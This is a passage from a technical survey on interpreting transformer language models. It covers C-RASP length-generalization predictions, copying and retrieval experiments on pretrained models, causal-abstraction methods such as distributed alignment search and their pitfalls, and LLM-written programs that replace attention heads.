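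The researchers then changed one value inside the sparse model and used the bridge to carry the change into the dense model. On a string that began with a double quote, they set the sparse model's quote-type value to what it would be for a single quote. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, they changed a value that marks lines ending in a colon, such as `while True:`. The dense model became more likely to write a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

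The first test suggests that the dense model stores the quote type in a form the bridge can find, and that its later layers use it. It does not show that the dense model computes the quote type by the same steps as the sparse circuit, since many computations could produce the same value. Training also pushed the sparse model to resemble the dense one, so some likeness between them is expected. The evidence so far comes from two tasks and one very small dense model.

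Gao and colleagues consider it too expensive to build a sparse counterpart that covers all of a frontier model's training data. They suggest instead building a bridged sparse model for one narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

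## Program-based predictions tested on pretrained language models

A program can be useful even if nobody finds it inside a model. If transformers handle long inputs only on tasks that have a certain kind of program, researchers can predict where a model will fail by checking whether such a program exists. The decompilation results on small transformers mostly fit this idea. Language models are a harder test because they are much larger and have already learned from huge amounts of text.

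### C-RASP

Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced C-RASP in 2024 as a version of RASP built on counting. Each position holds true-or-false values and whole numbers. A program can check which token is at a position, combine conditions with "and" and "not", and add, subtract and compare numbers. It can also count how many positions so far meet a condition, which is the only way to move information between positions. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, added two kinds of positional information: fixed distances, such as "the position just before this one", and repeating patterns, such as "every third position".

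C-RASP has no counterpart to the `==` that lets a RASP program compare tokens at different positions. To find what followed the current token earlier in the text, a C-RASP program has to go through every possible pair of tokens. In loose notation:

```
PREV_a(i)  = position i−1 holds a
PAIR_ab(i) = at least one position j ≤ i holds b and has PREV_a(j)
NEXT_a(i)  = for some token s, position i holds s and PAIR_sa(i)
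```

If the text is "k 4 r 7 m" and the current token is "r", then PREV_r is true at the position of "7", so PAIR_r7 is true and the program outputs "7". This is the induction head written as counts. With 62 letters and digits, the second line represents 62 × 62 = 3,844 separate checks, so few people would want to read the full program. For prediction, it only matters that the same program works on strings of any length.

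### The length-generalization conjecture

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* proposed that a transformer that learns a task on short inputs will also do it on longer ones (length-generalize) if the task has a simple program in RASP-L. RASP-L had no complete definition, so it was hard to prove that a task had no program in it. C-RASP makes such proofs possible, and the conjecture is now usually that transformers will length-generalize on tasks with a C-RASP program and tend to fail on longer inputs otherwise.

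Huang, Yang and colleagues proved the first half for an idealized kind of training. The learner chooses roughly the simplest transformer that is right on every input up to half its maximum length, where "simple" means few layers and heads, low numerical precision and small weights. If the task has a program, the penalty on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong one fails at some input length, so once the training inputs are long enough, only correct algorithms remain.

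Real training uses gradient descent on a sample of inputs, and the theorem does not give the input length at which every wrong algorithm is ruled out. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the most predictive notion available, but cites a proof that these lengths cannot be computed for C-RASP in general. The theorem covers only models with learned absolute positions or no positional encoding, while most current language models use RoPE, which encodes the distance between tokens by rotating queries and keys. The second half of the conjecture rests mainly on experiments.

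In those experiments, the predictions held for small models. Huang, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. Of 17 formal languages, they found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. The models generalized to the longer inputs on the 13 but not on the other four. However, a model in the later decompilation study did succeed on one of those four, flip-flop. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found the same split when training on lengths up to 200 and testing up to 500.

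The method also applies to tasks that look less artificial. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) considers a standard planning formalism in which each action can switch facts on or off. To determine whether a door is open at the end of a plan, for example, a model has to find the last action that opened or closed it. This is a form of the flip-flop task, so the prediction is that transformers will struggle to check plans longer than those they trained on.

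### Ten retrieval and copying tasks

In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used six retrieval tasks and four copying tasks to test whether these limits survive pretraining. In the retrieval examples below, the model sees the text "k 4 r 7 p r 2 m" followed by a query token.

| Task | Example | C-RASP program? |
|---|---|---|
| Token after a query that occurs once | p → r | Yes |
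| Token before a query that occurs once | p → 7 | Yes |
| Token after the query's first occurrence | r → 7 | Yes |
| Token before the query's first occurrence | r → 4 | Yes |
| Token after the query's last occurrence | r → 2 | No |
| Token before the query's last occurrence | r → p | No |
| Copy a string without repeated tokens | k 4 r 7 → k 4 r 7 | Yes |
| Reverse a string without repeated tokens | k 4 r 7 → 7 r 4 k | Yes |
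| Copy a string with repeated tokens | k 4 k 7 → k 4 k 7 | No |
| Reverse a string with repeated tokens | k 4 k 7 → 7 k 4 k | No |

The program for the first occurrence adds one condition to the three lines above. At each position, it counts how often the current token has appeared so far, and a count of 1 means this is the first occurrence. PREV_a is then true only if the previous position holds the first "a". In the example, "7" follows the first "r" and "2" follows the second, so only the pair "r 7" meets the condition and the program outputs "7".

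A program for the last occurrence would have to check that no "r" comes later, and it can't do this at any position. At each position it can count what came before, but whether that position holds the last "r" depends on what comes after. The query position follows the whole text, but there the program can only count the positions that meet a condition, not find the latest one. It could check the previous 20 positions one by one, since fixed distances are allowed, but the last "r" might be 21 positions back.

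The formal proof reduces the flip-flop problem, which C-RASP can't solve, to this retrieval task. If a C-RASP program could retrieve the token after the last occurrence of the query, it could also solve flip-flop. On a text made of "w 0", "w 1" and filler tokens, with "w" as the query, its answer would reveal whether the last block before the filler ended in 0 or 1.

Copying with repeats fails for a different reason. Everything a C-RASP program passes from the first half of a text to the second can be expressed as a fixed number of counts. If there are 20 counts and the string is 1,000 random bits, each count takes at most 10 bits to write down, so together they hold at most 200 of the 1,000 bits required to copy the string. For a 100-bit string, the same 20 counts could hold up to 140 bits, which is enough. The argument therefore shows that no single program can copy strings of every length,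 but it doesn't rule out a program that copies short ones.

The table also shows that direction never matters. Changing "after" to "before" only requires replacing PAIR_sa with PAIR_as in the program's last line.

### What the models did when prompted

Veitsman and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. They used strings of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 letters and digits, separated by spaces so that each character was one token. For each length, they generated 1,500 strings with each of three random seeds. Each prompt included a few solved examples.

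| Comparison | Prediction from C-RASP | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right or forward vs. left or backward | No difference | Right and forward better for every model, prompt and length |
| First vs. last occurrence | First easier | Models did poorly on both |
| Forward copying without vs. with repeats | Repeats harder | Near perfect on both |

Larger and instruction-tuned models did better in the leftward direction, but a clear gap remained. The gap also appeared when the prompt contained only examples and no instructions, so words such as "right" and "forward" can't explain it.

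All three comparisons appear to contradict the theory, but C-RASP predicts what happens on inputs longer than those in training, and pretraining data almost certainly includes repeated passages much longer than 50 tokens. The copying task was also easier than it sounds. When 50 symbols are drawn with equal probability from a set of 62, only about a quarter of the resulting strings contain a repeated pair of neighbouring symbols, and about one in 200 contains a repeated triple. A head that matches two or three tokens of context, like program C in the example about Tom, could therefore copy nearly all such strings.

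The poor retrieval results may partly reflect the prompts. Accuracy varied a lot across the 20 prompt templates, and was usually worst with bare examples and best with a formal mathematical rule and a worked example. A model that fails with one prompt but succeeds with another has the ability in some form, so failure with one prompt is weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

### Nonsense paragraphs and commit logs

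To test whether repetition causes copying errors in longer texts, the researchers asked the models to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of Lorem Ipsum, a pseudo-Latin filler text. They shuffled words and repeated sentences so that each paragraph contained only about 70 different tokens. About 32 of these were ambiguous, meaning that different tokens followed them at different points. With the same prompts, even the smaller models had copied 500 passages from recent research papers without a mistake.

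The researchers then found that the last correct token before each error was almost always ambiguous. In one case the original ended "tempora magnam." but the model continued with "velit", which had followed "magnam" earlier in the paragraph. It then produced another dozen or so tokens that were not in the original at that point.

This is the kind of mistake a copying mechanism makes when it matches on too little context. However, Veitsman and colleagues did not report how often the models made mistakes, and they excluded copies whose length was far from the original's. They report that a little under half of the distinct tokens in a paragraph are ambiguous, but not what share of the 500 positions those tokens fill. That share is probably higher, since a token must occur at least twice to be ambiguous. If so, errors would start at ambiguous tokens fairly often by chance, though probably not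 almost always.

The left-right gap also appeared in a practical task. Git, the version-control system, lists a project's changes from newest to oldest. Programmers need this order to undo a series of changes, but they need the oldest first to apply the changes to another branch with the command "cherry-pick". The researchers gave the models lists of 10 to 25 changes. The Llama models reproduced the lists almost perfectly in the original order and did worse in reverse. The Qwen models scored 10% or less in early trials, even on five changes, so the researchers excluded them from the comparison.

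### Fine-tuning

Prompting can't separate what a model is able to learn from what its training happened to cover, so Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on each task separately, with 45,000 to 100,000 training examples. The training inputs had at most 100 tokens, and the test inputs had 101 to 200. In the test inputs for the retrieval tasks, the query token appeared only in the first half of the text, so a model that only checked recent tokens would fail.

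The results matched C-RASP's predictions on all ten tasks. Accuracy on the longer inputs stayed perfect for the six tasks that have a C-RASP program and dropped for the four that don't, even though training loss reached zero on all ten. The gap between left and right largely disappeared. The model was now perfect at retrieval from the first occurrence, where the prompted models had done badly.

This is the best evidence that the theory applies to a pretrained model, but it comes from one model, which uses the absolute positions the theorem assumes. Results for RoPE matched the theory less closely. Small RoPE models trained from scratch to copy strings without repeats did not generalize perfectly, although the task has a program. Models trained on retrieval instead, and applied one token at a time, gave the predicted result. So such a solution exists for RoPE models, but ordinary training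 on the copying task did not produce it.

### Induction and anti-induction heads

In loose RASP, the rightward and leftward tasks use the same two parts in swapped roles:

```
right = aggregate(select(prev, tokens, ==), tokens)
left  = aggregate(select(tokens, tokens, ==), prev)
```

The first line is the induction head, unchanged from the copying program. The second line finds an earlier copy of the current token, ignoring the current position, and returns the token stored there. Veitsman and colleagues call a head that does this an anti-induction head.

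They looked for induction heads and anti-induction heads in the models and cut the connections that each mechanism relies on, in all heads at once. Cutting induction made forward copying collapse but barely changed backward copying, and cutting anti-induction did the reverse. In the fine-tuned models, cutting the relevant mechanism reduced accuracy to zero, while cutting the other had no effect. Fine-tuning on forward copying had strengthened the attention of induction heads, and fine-tuning on backward copying had strengthened that of anti-induction heads.

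The researchers suggest that pretraining favours induction because it is more useful for predicting ordinary text. This is plausible, since a language model predicts what comes next and rarely has to name what came before. However, the researchers did not examine the training data.

A C-RASP program therefore describes what the architecture can learn to do at any length, but not what pretraining has strengthened. Both the rightward and the leftward program exist, and neither shows which one a particular model runs well. Someone deploying a model needs both kinds of information. If a task has a program and the model does badly, fine-tuning may fix it. If the task has no program, fine-tuning may only make the failures rarer or move them to longer inputs, and Veitsman and colleagues suggest giving the model a copy-and-paste tool instead.

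### Tests on newer models

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared C-RASP with six other theories of what transformers can do. They trained small transformers on instances up to size 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They also tested five pretrained language models, with reasoning switched off, on instances up to size 128. C-RASP's predictions matched the outcomes more often than those of any other theory, in 13 of 16 cases for the small models and 12 of 17 for the language models.

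The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the language models succeeded on only two of the 17 tasks, and a rule that always predicts failure would be right on the other 15. C-RASP did worse than this rule because it wrongly predicted success at finding the majority in a string of bits and at three bracket tasks, and failure at checking whether a listed graph contains a given connection. For the small models, the same rule would be right on 10 of 16 tasks, so C-RASP did better than the rule there.

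The predictions also apply only to models that answer immediately. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at every size tested. In that mode it can write down intermediate steps and read them back, which none of the seven theories covers.

One of the small-model results is a possible counterexample. In the "1-hop induction" task, the model has to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and return what followed it. No C-RASP program can do this, but 5 of 27 model configurations produced a model that still worked at eight times the longest training size. Altabaa and colleagues think the C-RASP prediction is wrong here because C-RASP has no attention that depends on a match between query and key. They also prove that for some lookup tasks a C-RASP program has to be exponentially larger than a single softmax head.

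A simpler explanation may be that a model can pass the test by checking only the last 20 positions, which C-RASP with fixed distances also allows. The test strings used four symbols and never repeated one immediately. Under the rule that generated them, the current symbol's most recent earlier occurrence is within 20 positions more than 99.9% of the time. The fine-tuning test on GPT-2 was harder to pass this way because it kept the query token out of the second half of the text, and the model did lose accuracy on that test. Repeating the 1-hop experiment with long gaps between occurrences would show which explanation is right.

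Recent models still have trouble copying strings with repeats, the other predicted failure. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings of two symbols, from 128 to about 4,000 tokens long, and on lists of 200 to 500 numbers. Accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50%. In another test, they repeated a short block until the string had 1,000 tokens, then flipped some tokens at random. All three models copied worse when fewer tokens were flipped, which left more of the repetition intact. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on copying did not remove the problem.

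More ordinary documents also cause copying errors. In *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro reproduced 97% of code passages exactly, but only 77% of literary passages and 56% of contract passages. Contracts may be harder because they reuse a lot of phrasing, but these scores don't separate repetition from other causes.

Wen and colleagues think models copy by both matching the local context and working out the position of the next token to copy. The attention patterns of a small model they trained showed signs of both methods. They also proved that a two-layer RoPE transformer can copy every binary string up to a certain length, but their construction needs larger weights for longer strings. This fits the C-RASP result, which rules out a single program for all lengths but allows a separate solution for each length.

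They then changed the positional encoding to give each token a row and a column, with each line break starting a new row. If the copy begins on a new line, each token's source is in an earlier row at a fixed column offset, however long the string is. One-layer models trained on strings of up to 100 tokens copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times that length. The C-RASP proof assumes positions in a single line, so the limit it predicts on copying applies to transformers with that kind of encoding, and a different design can avoid it.

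## Small programs matched to the internals of language models

A C-RASP program can predict what a transformer can learn even if it doesn't describe how any particular model works. To show that a language model runs a given program, researchers must find the program's variables inside the model and check that the model uses them as the program does. They have had some success with programs a few lines long in models of up to 405 billion parameters, on prompts that follow fixed templates.

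### Causal abstraction

The theory behind these tests, causal abstraction, treats a program and a network as systems of causes and effects. A network implements a program if each of the program's variables has a counterpart in the network, and changing that counterpart affects the network's answer just as changing the variable affects the program's.

Researchers usually change a variable with an interchange intervention, which copies its value from one run into another in both the program and the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the program and the network give the same answer. Causal scrubbing uses swaps that should leave a model's behaviour unchanged. An interchange intervention can also use swaps that should change the answer, and the program then predicts the new one.

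Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied this to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions. Their prompt gives a price range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and asks for a "Yes" if the amount that follows is within the range and a "No" if it isn't. With this range, the right answer is "Yes" for 3.50 and "No" for 9.50. One program for the task has two true-or-false variables:

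```
above_low  = amount >= low
below_high = amount <= high
answer     = "Yes" if above_low and below_high else "No"
```

Suppose the amount is 9.50 in the main run and 1.00 in a second run. The researcher copies `below_high` from the second run into the main run.

| Run | above_low | below_high | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.50 | true | false | No |
| 1.00 | false | true | No |
| 9.50, with `below_high` from the 1.00 run | true | true | Yes |

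If Alpaca runs this program, the same swap inside the model should change its answer for 9.50 dollars to "Yes". Copying the other run's answer could not produce this result, because both original runs end in "No". If `above_low` were copied instead, the 9.50 run would fail both checks, and the answer should stay "No".

### Finding the variables in Alpaca

In the code, `below_high` is a named variable, but in Alpaca it may be spread over many of the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state at each token. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for it by rotating the hidden state into new coordinates.

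Suppose a model stores a variable in the sum of two numbers and something unrelated in their difference. The main run has (3, 1) and the second run has (5, 5). To copy the variable across, the researcher takes the second run's sum, 10, keeps the main run's difference, 2, and converts back to get (6, 4). Copying only the first number would give (5, 1), which has neither the second run's sum nor the main run's difference.

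For Alpaca, the rotation is a matrix with 16.8 million entries, which DAS learns by gradient descent. Each training step takes a pair of prompts, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and adjusts the matrix so that Alpaca's answer after the swap moves closer to the program's. In the original method, someone had to choose how many coordinates to swap. Boundless DAS, a version introduced by Wu, Geiger and colleagues, learns this number too. It starts by swapping a fraction of each coordinate, then gradually moves each fraction to 0 or 1. Where it found a match, a variable took up 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 coordinates.

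They fitted the method at seven of Alpaca's 32 layers and at each token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt, and compared four programs.

| Program | Internal variable | Best score | Score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both boundaries | One check for each bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
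| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds, stored as one item | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

All four programs answer every prompt correctly, so the test had to use Alpaca's internals to distinguish them. Alpaca was right only 85% of the time, so a score near 0.85 is about as high as one could expect, although a swap sometimes puts the model in a state from which it answers better. The result is clear evidence for boundary checks, but not for the one-boundary program over the two-boundary one, because the one-boundary program claims less about the model and is easier to fit.

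The match also held when the prompt changed. The researchers fitted a rotation on prompts with the bounds 5.49 and 8.49, then used it unchanged on prompts with 2.51 and 5.51. The score was 0.94 on the original bounds and 0.95 on the new ones. It was 0.83 both when irrelevant text preceded the instruction and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly, the score was 0.71, which suggests that the model makes the same checks on those prompts and goes wrong for some other reason.

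The prompts were still narrow. Amounts ran from 0.00 to 9.99, and the two bounds were always between 2.50 and 7.50 apart because Alpaca made too many errors otherwise. The program also treats `amount >= low` as a single step, so it leaves out how a language model compares two decimal numbers, which is arguably the harder part of the task.

### The indirect-object circuit

Before this method existed, researchers worked out, largely by hand, a mechanism GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. According to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang, Buck Shlegeris and others, some attention heads detect the name that occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

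The behaviour is a convenient test case because a short rule describes it: output whichever of the two names occurs only once. The sentences are built from templates in which one of two people gives or says something to the other. A circuit found on these sentences doesn't show what GPT-2 does when there are three people, or when a pronoun replaces the second "John".

Later researchers restated the behaviour as a program with one variable, which records the order of the names. In the example the order is ABBA (Mary, John, John, and then Mary as the answer), so the program outputs the first name. If a swap changes the variable to ABAB, the program should output the second name, "John".

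### Keeping track of what characters believe

More recent programs cover tasks that look less like arithmetic. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how language models answer questions about stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The prompt asks what one of them believes a container holds, and the correct answer is "unknown" if that person didn't see it filled. The main experiments use Llama-3-70B.

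In the proposed program, the model labels each character, object and drink as first or second in the story. It then answers in two steps:

```
i      = label of the drink that belongs with this character and this object
answer = the drink with label i
```

Prakash and colleagues call each step a lookback, because the model uses a stored label to look up something earlier in the text. To test the second step, they paired the story with a second story that introduces Carla first and has new drinks, so the right answer about Carla's cup is "tea", the first drink. They copied the hidden state at the final token from the tea story into the coffee story. After layer 56, this made the model answer "tea" in all 80 test cases. Between layers 34 and 52, it made the model answer "beer".

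"Beer" is the first drink in the original story and isn't the answer to either prompt. The copied state must therefore have carried something like "the first one", which the model then looked up in the story it was reading. This result would be hard to explain if the middle layers already held the name of the drink.

When the prompt adds that one character can see the other's actions, the researchers propose a third lookback that fetches information about the observed character. The swaps show roughly where this happens. The relevant information is at the visibility sentence up to layer 23 and at the question from layer 31. The researchers could not determine exactly what the model fetches, because with only two characters several possibilities give the same predictions.

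Prakash and colleagues report supporting results for Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-405B and an existing collection of stories called BigToM. But each main experiment used 80 cases that the model had already answered correctly. Each case had two characters, two objects and instructions on when to say "unknown". In such stories, a label can take only two values.

### Matching people to what they love

A program can seem to describe a model correctly on short lists and fail on longer ones. Language models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" by linking, or binding, each person to a thing mentioned with them. Earlier studies with two or three pairs found that models store the position of the right pair and retrieve the answer from that position. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this program on lists of up to 20 groups and compared it with two others.

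Their swaps use pairs of prompts for which the three programs predict different answers.

- Main prompt: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Second prompt: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The researchers copied the hidden state at the last token of the second prompt into the main one.

| Program | What the copied state contains | Predicted answer in the main prompt |
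|---|---|---|
| Positional | "Second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |

If the swap had no effect, the model would still answer "tea".

The reflexive program is needed for questions in the other direction, such as "Who loves tea?" When a model reads "Tim loves tea", it can't copy "tea" to the word "Tim", because attention only passes information from earlier words to later ones. So the model can't answer by searching for a "Tim" labeled "tea", and some earlier step has to supply a pointer to "Tim". In the swap above, "pie" was also the right answer to the second prompt, so the researchers needed a separate experiment to show that the state contained a pointer and not just the answer.

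In Gemma-2-2B with 20 groups, the positional program described the model well only when the position was near the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the answers. In many of the others, the model picked an entity close to the stored position. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence in the middle of the list.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a model that mixes all three, with the balance depending on where the entities are in the list. They report 95% agreement between its predicted next-token distribution and the language model's. They found the same pattern in nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, testing all nine on two tasks and two of them on ten tasks. The mixture also carried over to longer inputs with ordinary text between the groups. Every task used fixed templates in which no entity appeared in more than one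 group.

A researcher who tested lists of no more than three pairs would have wrongly concluded that the positional program works for longer lists. The belief-tracking program also relies on order labels, which is a reason to doubt that it would hold unchanged for a story with 20 characters. The better account of binding is less compact than the one it replaced, because it has to include the weight each mechanism gets at each position.

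### Different programs for different inputs

If 70% of swaps succeed, it's unclear whether the program is right about 70% of inputs or slightly wrong about all of them. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) addressed this by assigning different inputs to different programs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and looked for partial sums inside it.

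Up to layer 4, swaps could change each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. Between those layers, no single program fitted well, though "add the first two numbers, then the third" did better than the other orders. The researchers concluded that at a given layer the network is further along with some sums than with others. Their procedure assigns each program as many inputs as possible while keeping its score above a chosen threshold.

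A program whose only variable is the total scored perfectly at every layer, but it is useless as an explanation because it describes only that the network produces an answer. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also report the share of inputs assigned to programs that describe more than this.

They did the same for a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as evaluating "not (not X and Y)". When they required every swap to succeed, single programs covered at most half of the inputs, while two combinations covered 75% and 88%. When they accepted a score of 0.8, single programs covered all the inputs, so the combinations had no advantage.

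A combination like this is a weaker program-level hypothesis than it sounds, because the procedure lists the inputs that belong to each program but gives no rule for assigning new ones. A list is enough for 64 logic problems or 1,000 sums, where researchers can try every input, but nobody can list all the inputs to a language model.

### A common benchmark

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because each uses its own task, model and swaps. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that provides shared tasks, models and swaps. One part ranks methods for finding circuits, and the other ranks methods for finding a program's variables in a hidden state. The table gives each language model's accuracy on four of the benchmark's question sets.

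| Model | Indirect object | Colour of an object, multiple choice | Two-digit addition | School science, easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71% | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83% | 100% | 65% | 79% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 37% | 73% |
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The accuracies matter because looking for an addition program makes little sense in a model that can't add. The science questions come from a benchmark that developers use for language models, so they are closer to ordinary use than most prompts in this literature.

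DAS did best at finding variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than raw neurons. DAS has the advantage of being trained on the hypothesized program, whereas an autoencoder learns its features without one. This suggests that current methods work best when a researcher already has the right program in mind.

In a competition built on the benchmark later that year, non-linear methods improved scores substantially further, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Unlike a rotation, which can only turn the hidden state, a non-linear mapping can also bend and fold it. The better scores could mean that language models store some variables in complicated ways, but they could also come from the mapping itself.

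### The free-mapping objection

DAS trains a mapping until the network appears to run the program, but a flexible enough mapping could carry out the program's computation itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The proof's main assumptions are that every layer retains enough information to identify the input and that, at every layer, each possible answer can be produced by some hidden state.

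An unrestricted mapping can act as a lookup table. After a swap, the new coordinates combine parts from two runs. Since the hidden states identify their inputs, the mapping can be used to determine both inputs and the answer the program would give. It then returns a hidden state that makes the rest of the network give that answer, even if the network never computes the program's variables.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried this on the indirect-object task, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the program that records the order of the names. Only the 160-million and 410-million models had learned the task. Yet with a flexible non-linear mapping, the program matched randomly initialized copies of all the models with a score of 100%.

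A high score can still be meaningful, but researchers need to explain what else could have produced it, and they have several ways to check.

**Untrained networks.** Wu, Geiger and colleagues had compared trained and untrained networks on the price task two years earlier. In an untrained LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, Boundless DAS reached an accuracy of at most 0.69, close to the 0.66 that comes from always giving the most common answer. The fitted rotation then scored 0 on the changed prompts and 0 on another untrained copy. The match in Alpaca, the trained model, passed these tests.

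Testing on new inputs can also expose a mapping that has memorized its training data. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their flexible mapping on names it hadn't trained on, its score was low. Boundless DAS can also fail to find a match, as we would expect if it can't force one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used it to look for the carry in four-digit problems in two versions of a language model. On new problems, only 1.6% of swaps in one version and 12.5% in the other gave the predicted answer. The carry may still exist in a form the method can't find.

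The most common safeguard is to allow only rotations or other linear mappings. As one would hope, linear mappings in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model matched the program better as the model learned the task. But the restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that clearly don't, although it reports no known case of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained language model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much.

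### When a linear mapping is wrong too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that linear mappings can also produce false matches. In their thought experiment, a language model chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but connects its output to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. A false program in which the subject's gender determines the verb, with "is" for a man and "are" for a woman, could then match the model.

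A made-up example shows how a linear mapping can make this program appear true. Suppose the gender neuron is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and the model's own number signal is −1 for singular and positive for plural.

| Run | Gender | Number | Sum | Difference (gender − number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
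| Man, with the sum from the woman's run | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Copying the sum changes the number signal from −1 to 2, so the model writes "are". The false program predicted this, but the model never uses gender to choose a verb. The mapping created the link between gender and verb choice by combining two unrelated signals in one coordinate.

Real models often contain a direction that separates inputs by gender, whether or not they use it for the task. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used mappings slightly more flexible than rotations and found false matches of this kind in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

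Deleting the neuron would help expose the false match in the thought experiment, because the model's choice of verb would stay the same. Testing new inputs would not expose it, because the neuron responds to every male and female subject. Comparing the model with an untrained network would not expose it either, because the untrained network has no useful number signal for the mapping to use.

A method can also avoid the problem by not training the mapping on swaps. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that first fits a hypothesis about how a network represents a sequence, then uses the result to edit part of the representation. In small networks trained to manipulate strings of letters, these edits had the predicted effect almost every time.

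Researchers can also copy the whole hidden state at a token, which leaves no mapping to fit. If they did this with the man and woman sentences, the singular signal would come along with the gender signal and the verb would stay "is". The experiments on Bob and Carla's drinks and on who loves pie both used whole-state swaps, so the free-mapping objection doesn't apply to those results. But a whole-state swap moves everything the model has stored at that token, so researchers need carefully chosen pairs of prompts to find out which part changed the answer.

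## Programs put in place of attention heads and features

If a program correctly describes part of a model, the model should keep working when the program replaces that part. This test doesn't require searching a hidden state for the program's variables, so a flexible mapping can't produce a false match. Hayes and colleagues wrote Python programs for the attention heads of several language models and replaced the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads with the programs' output. In the best case, the models predicted text only slightly worse. This is weaker evidence for program-level hypotheses than it sounds, mainly because many of the replaced heads attend mostly to the first token, and a model can often lose such heads without much harm. Other work on GPT-2 small explains both which tokens heads attend to and what they write to the residual stream.

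### How a language model writes the programs

Each program is a Python function that takes a text and returns a head's attention pattern. To get examples, Hayes and colleagues ran the models on TinyStories and recorded the real patterns. For each head they kept the largest 2.5% of the weights and listed them as pairs of tokens in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, then wrote a function meant to reproduce the pattern. The function could use standard Python libraries, including spaCy and NLTK, which analyse grammar.

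The software ran each function and scored it zero if it crashed. In a single round of feedback, Claude saw the stories where its program had done best and worst, compared the real patterns with the predicted ones, and wrote a revised version. The researchers kept whichever version did better on other stories.

They did this for all 1,664 heads of BERT (an older model that reads text in both directions), GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama-3B. Claude wrote fewer than 4,000 candidates for about $150 in total, or nine cents per head. By comparison, OpenAI's researchers took about a day to trace each circuit by hand in their sparse models.

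Hayes, Andreas and Li, in *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments*, a project page from 2025, published three early examples. In one of them, each token attends equally to all the punctuation marks that come after it. Slightly simplified, the code is:

```
for i in range(n):
    marks = [j for j in range(i + 1, n) if is_punctuation(tokens[j])]
    for j in marks:
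        pattern[i, j] = 1 / len(marks)
```

Of the four models, only BERT could have a head like this, because the others never see later tokens. Another program parses the sentence with spaCy and links each word to the words that depend on it, such as a verb and its subject. The code is about a dozen lines long, but nearly all the information is in spaCy's parser, which is itself a trained model. Such a program could show that a head follows grammar, but not how a transformer works out the grammar.

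### Scoring a predicted pattern

Hayes and colleagues score a program by intersection-over-union, or IoU. For every pair of tokens they take the smaller and the larger of the real and the predicted weight, then divide the total of the smaller ones by the total of the larger ones:

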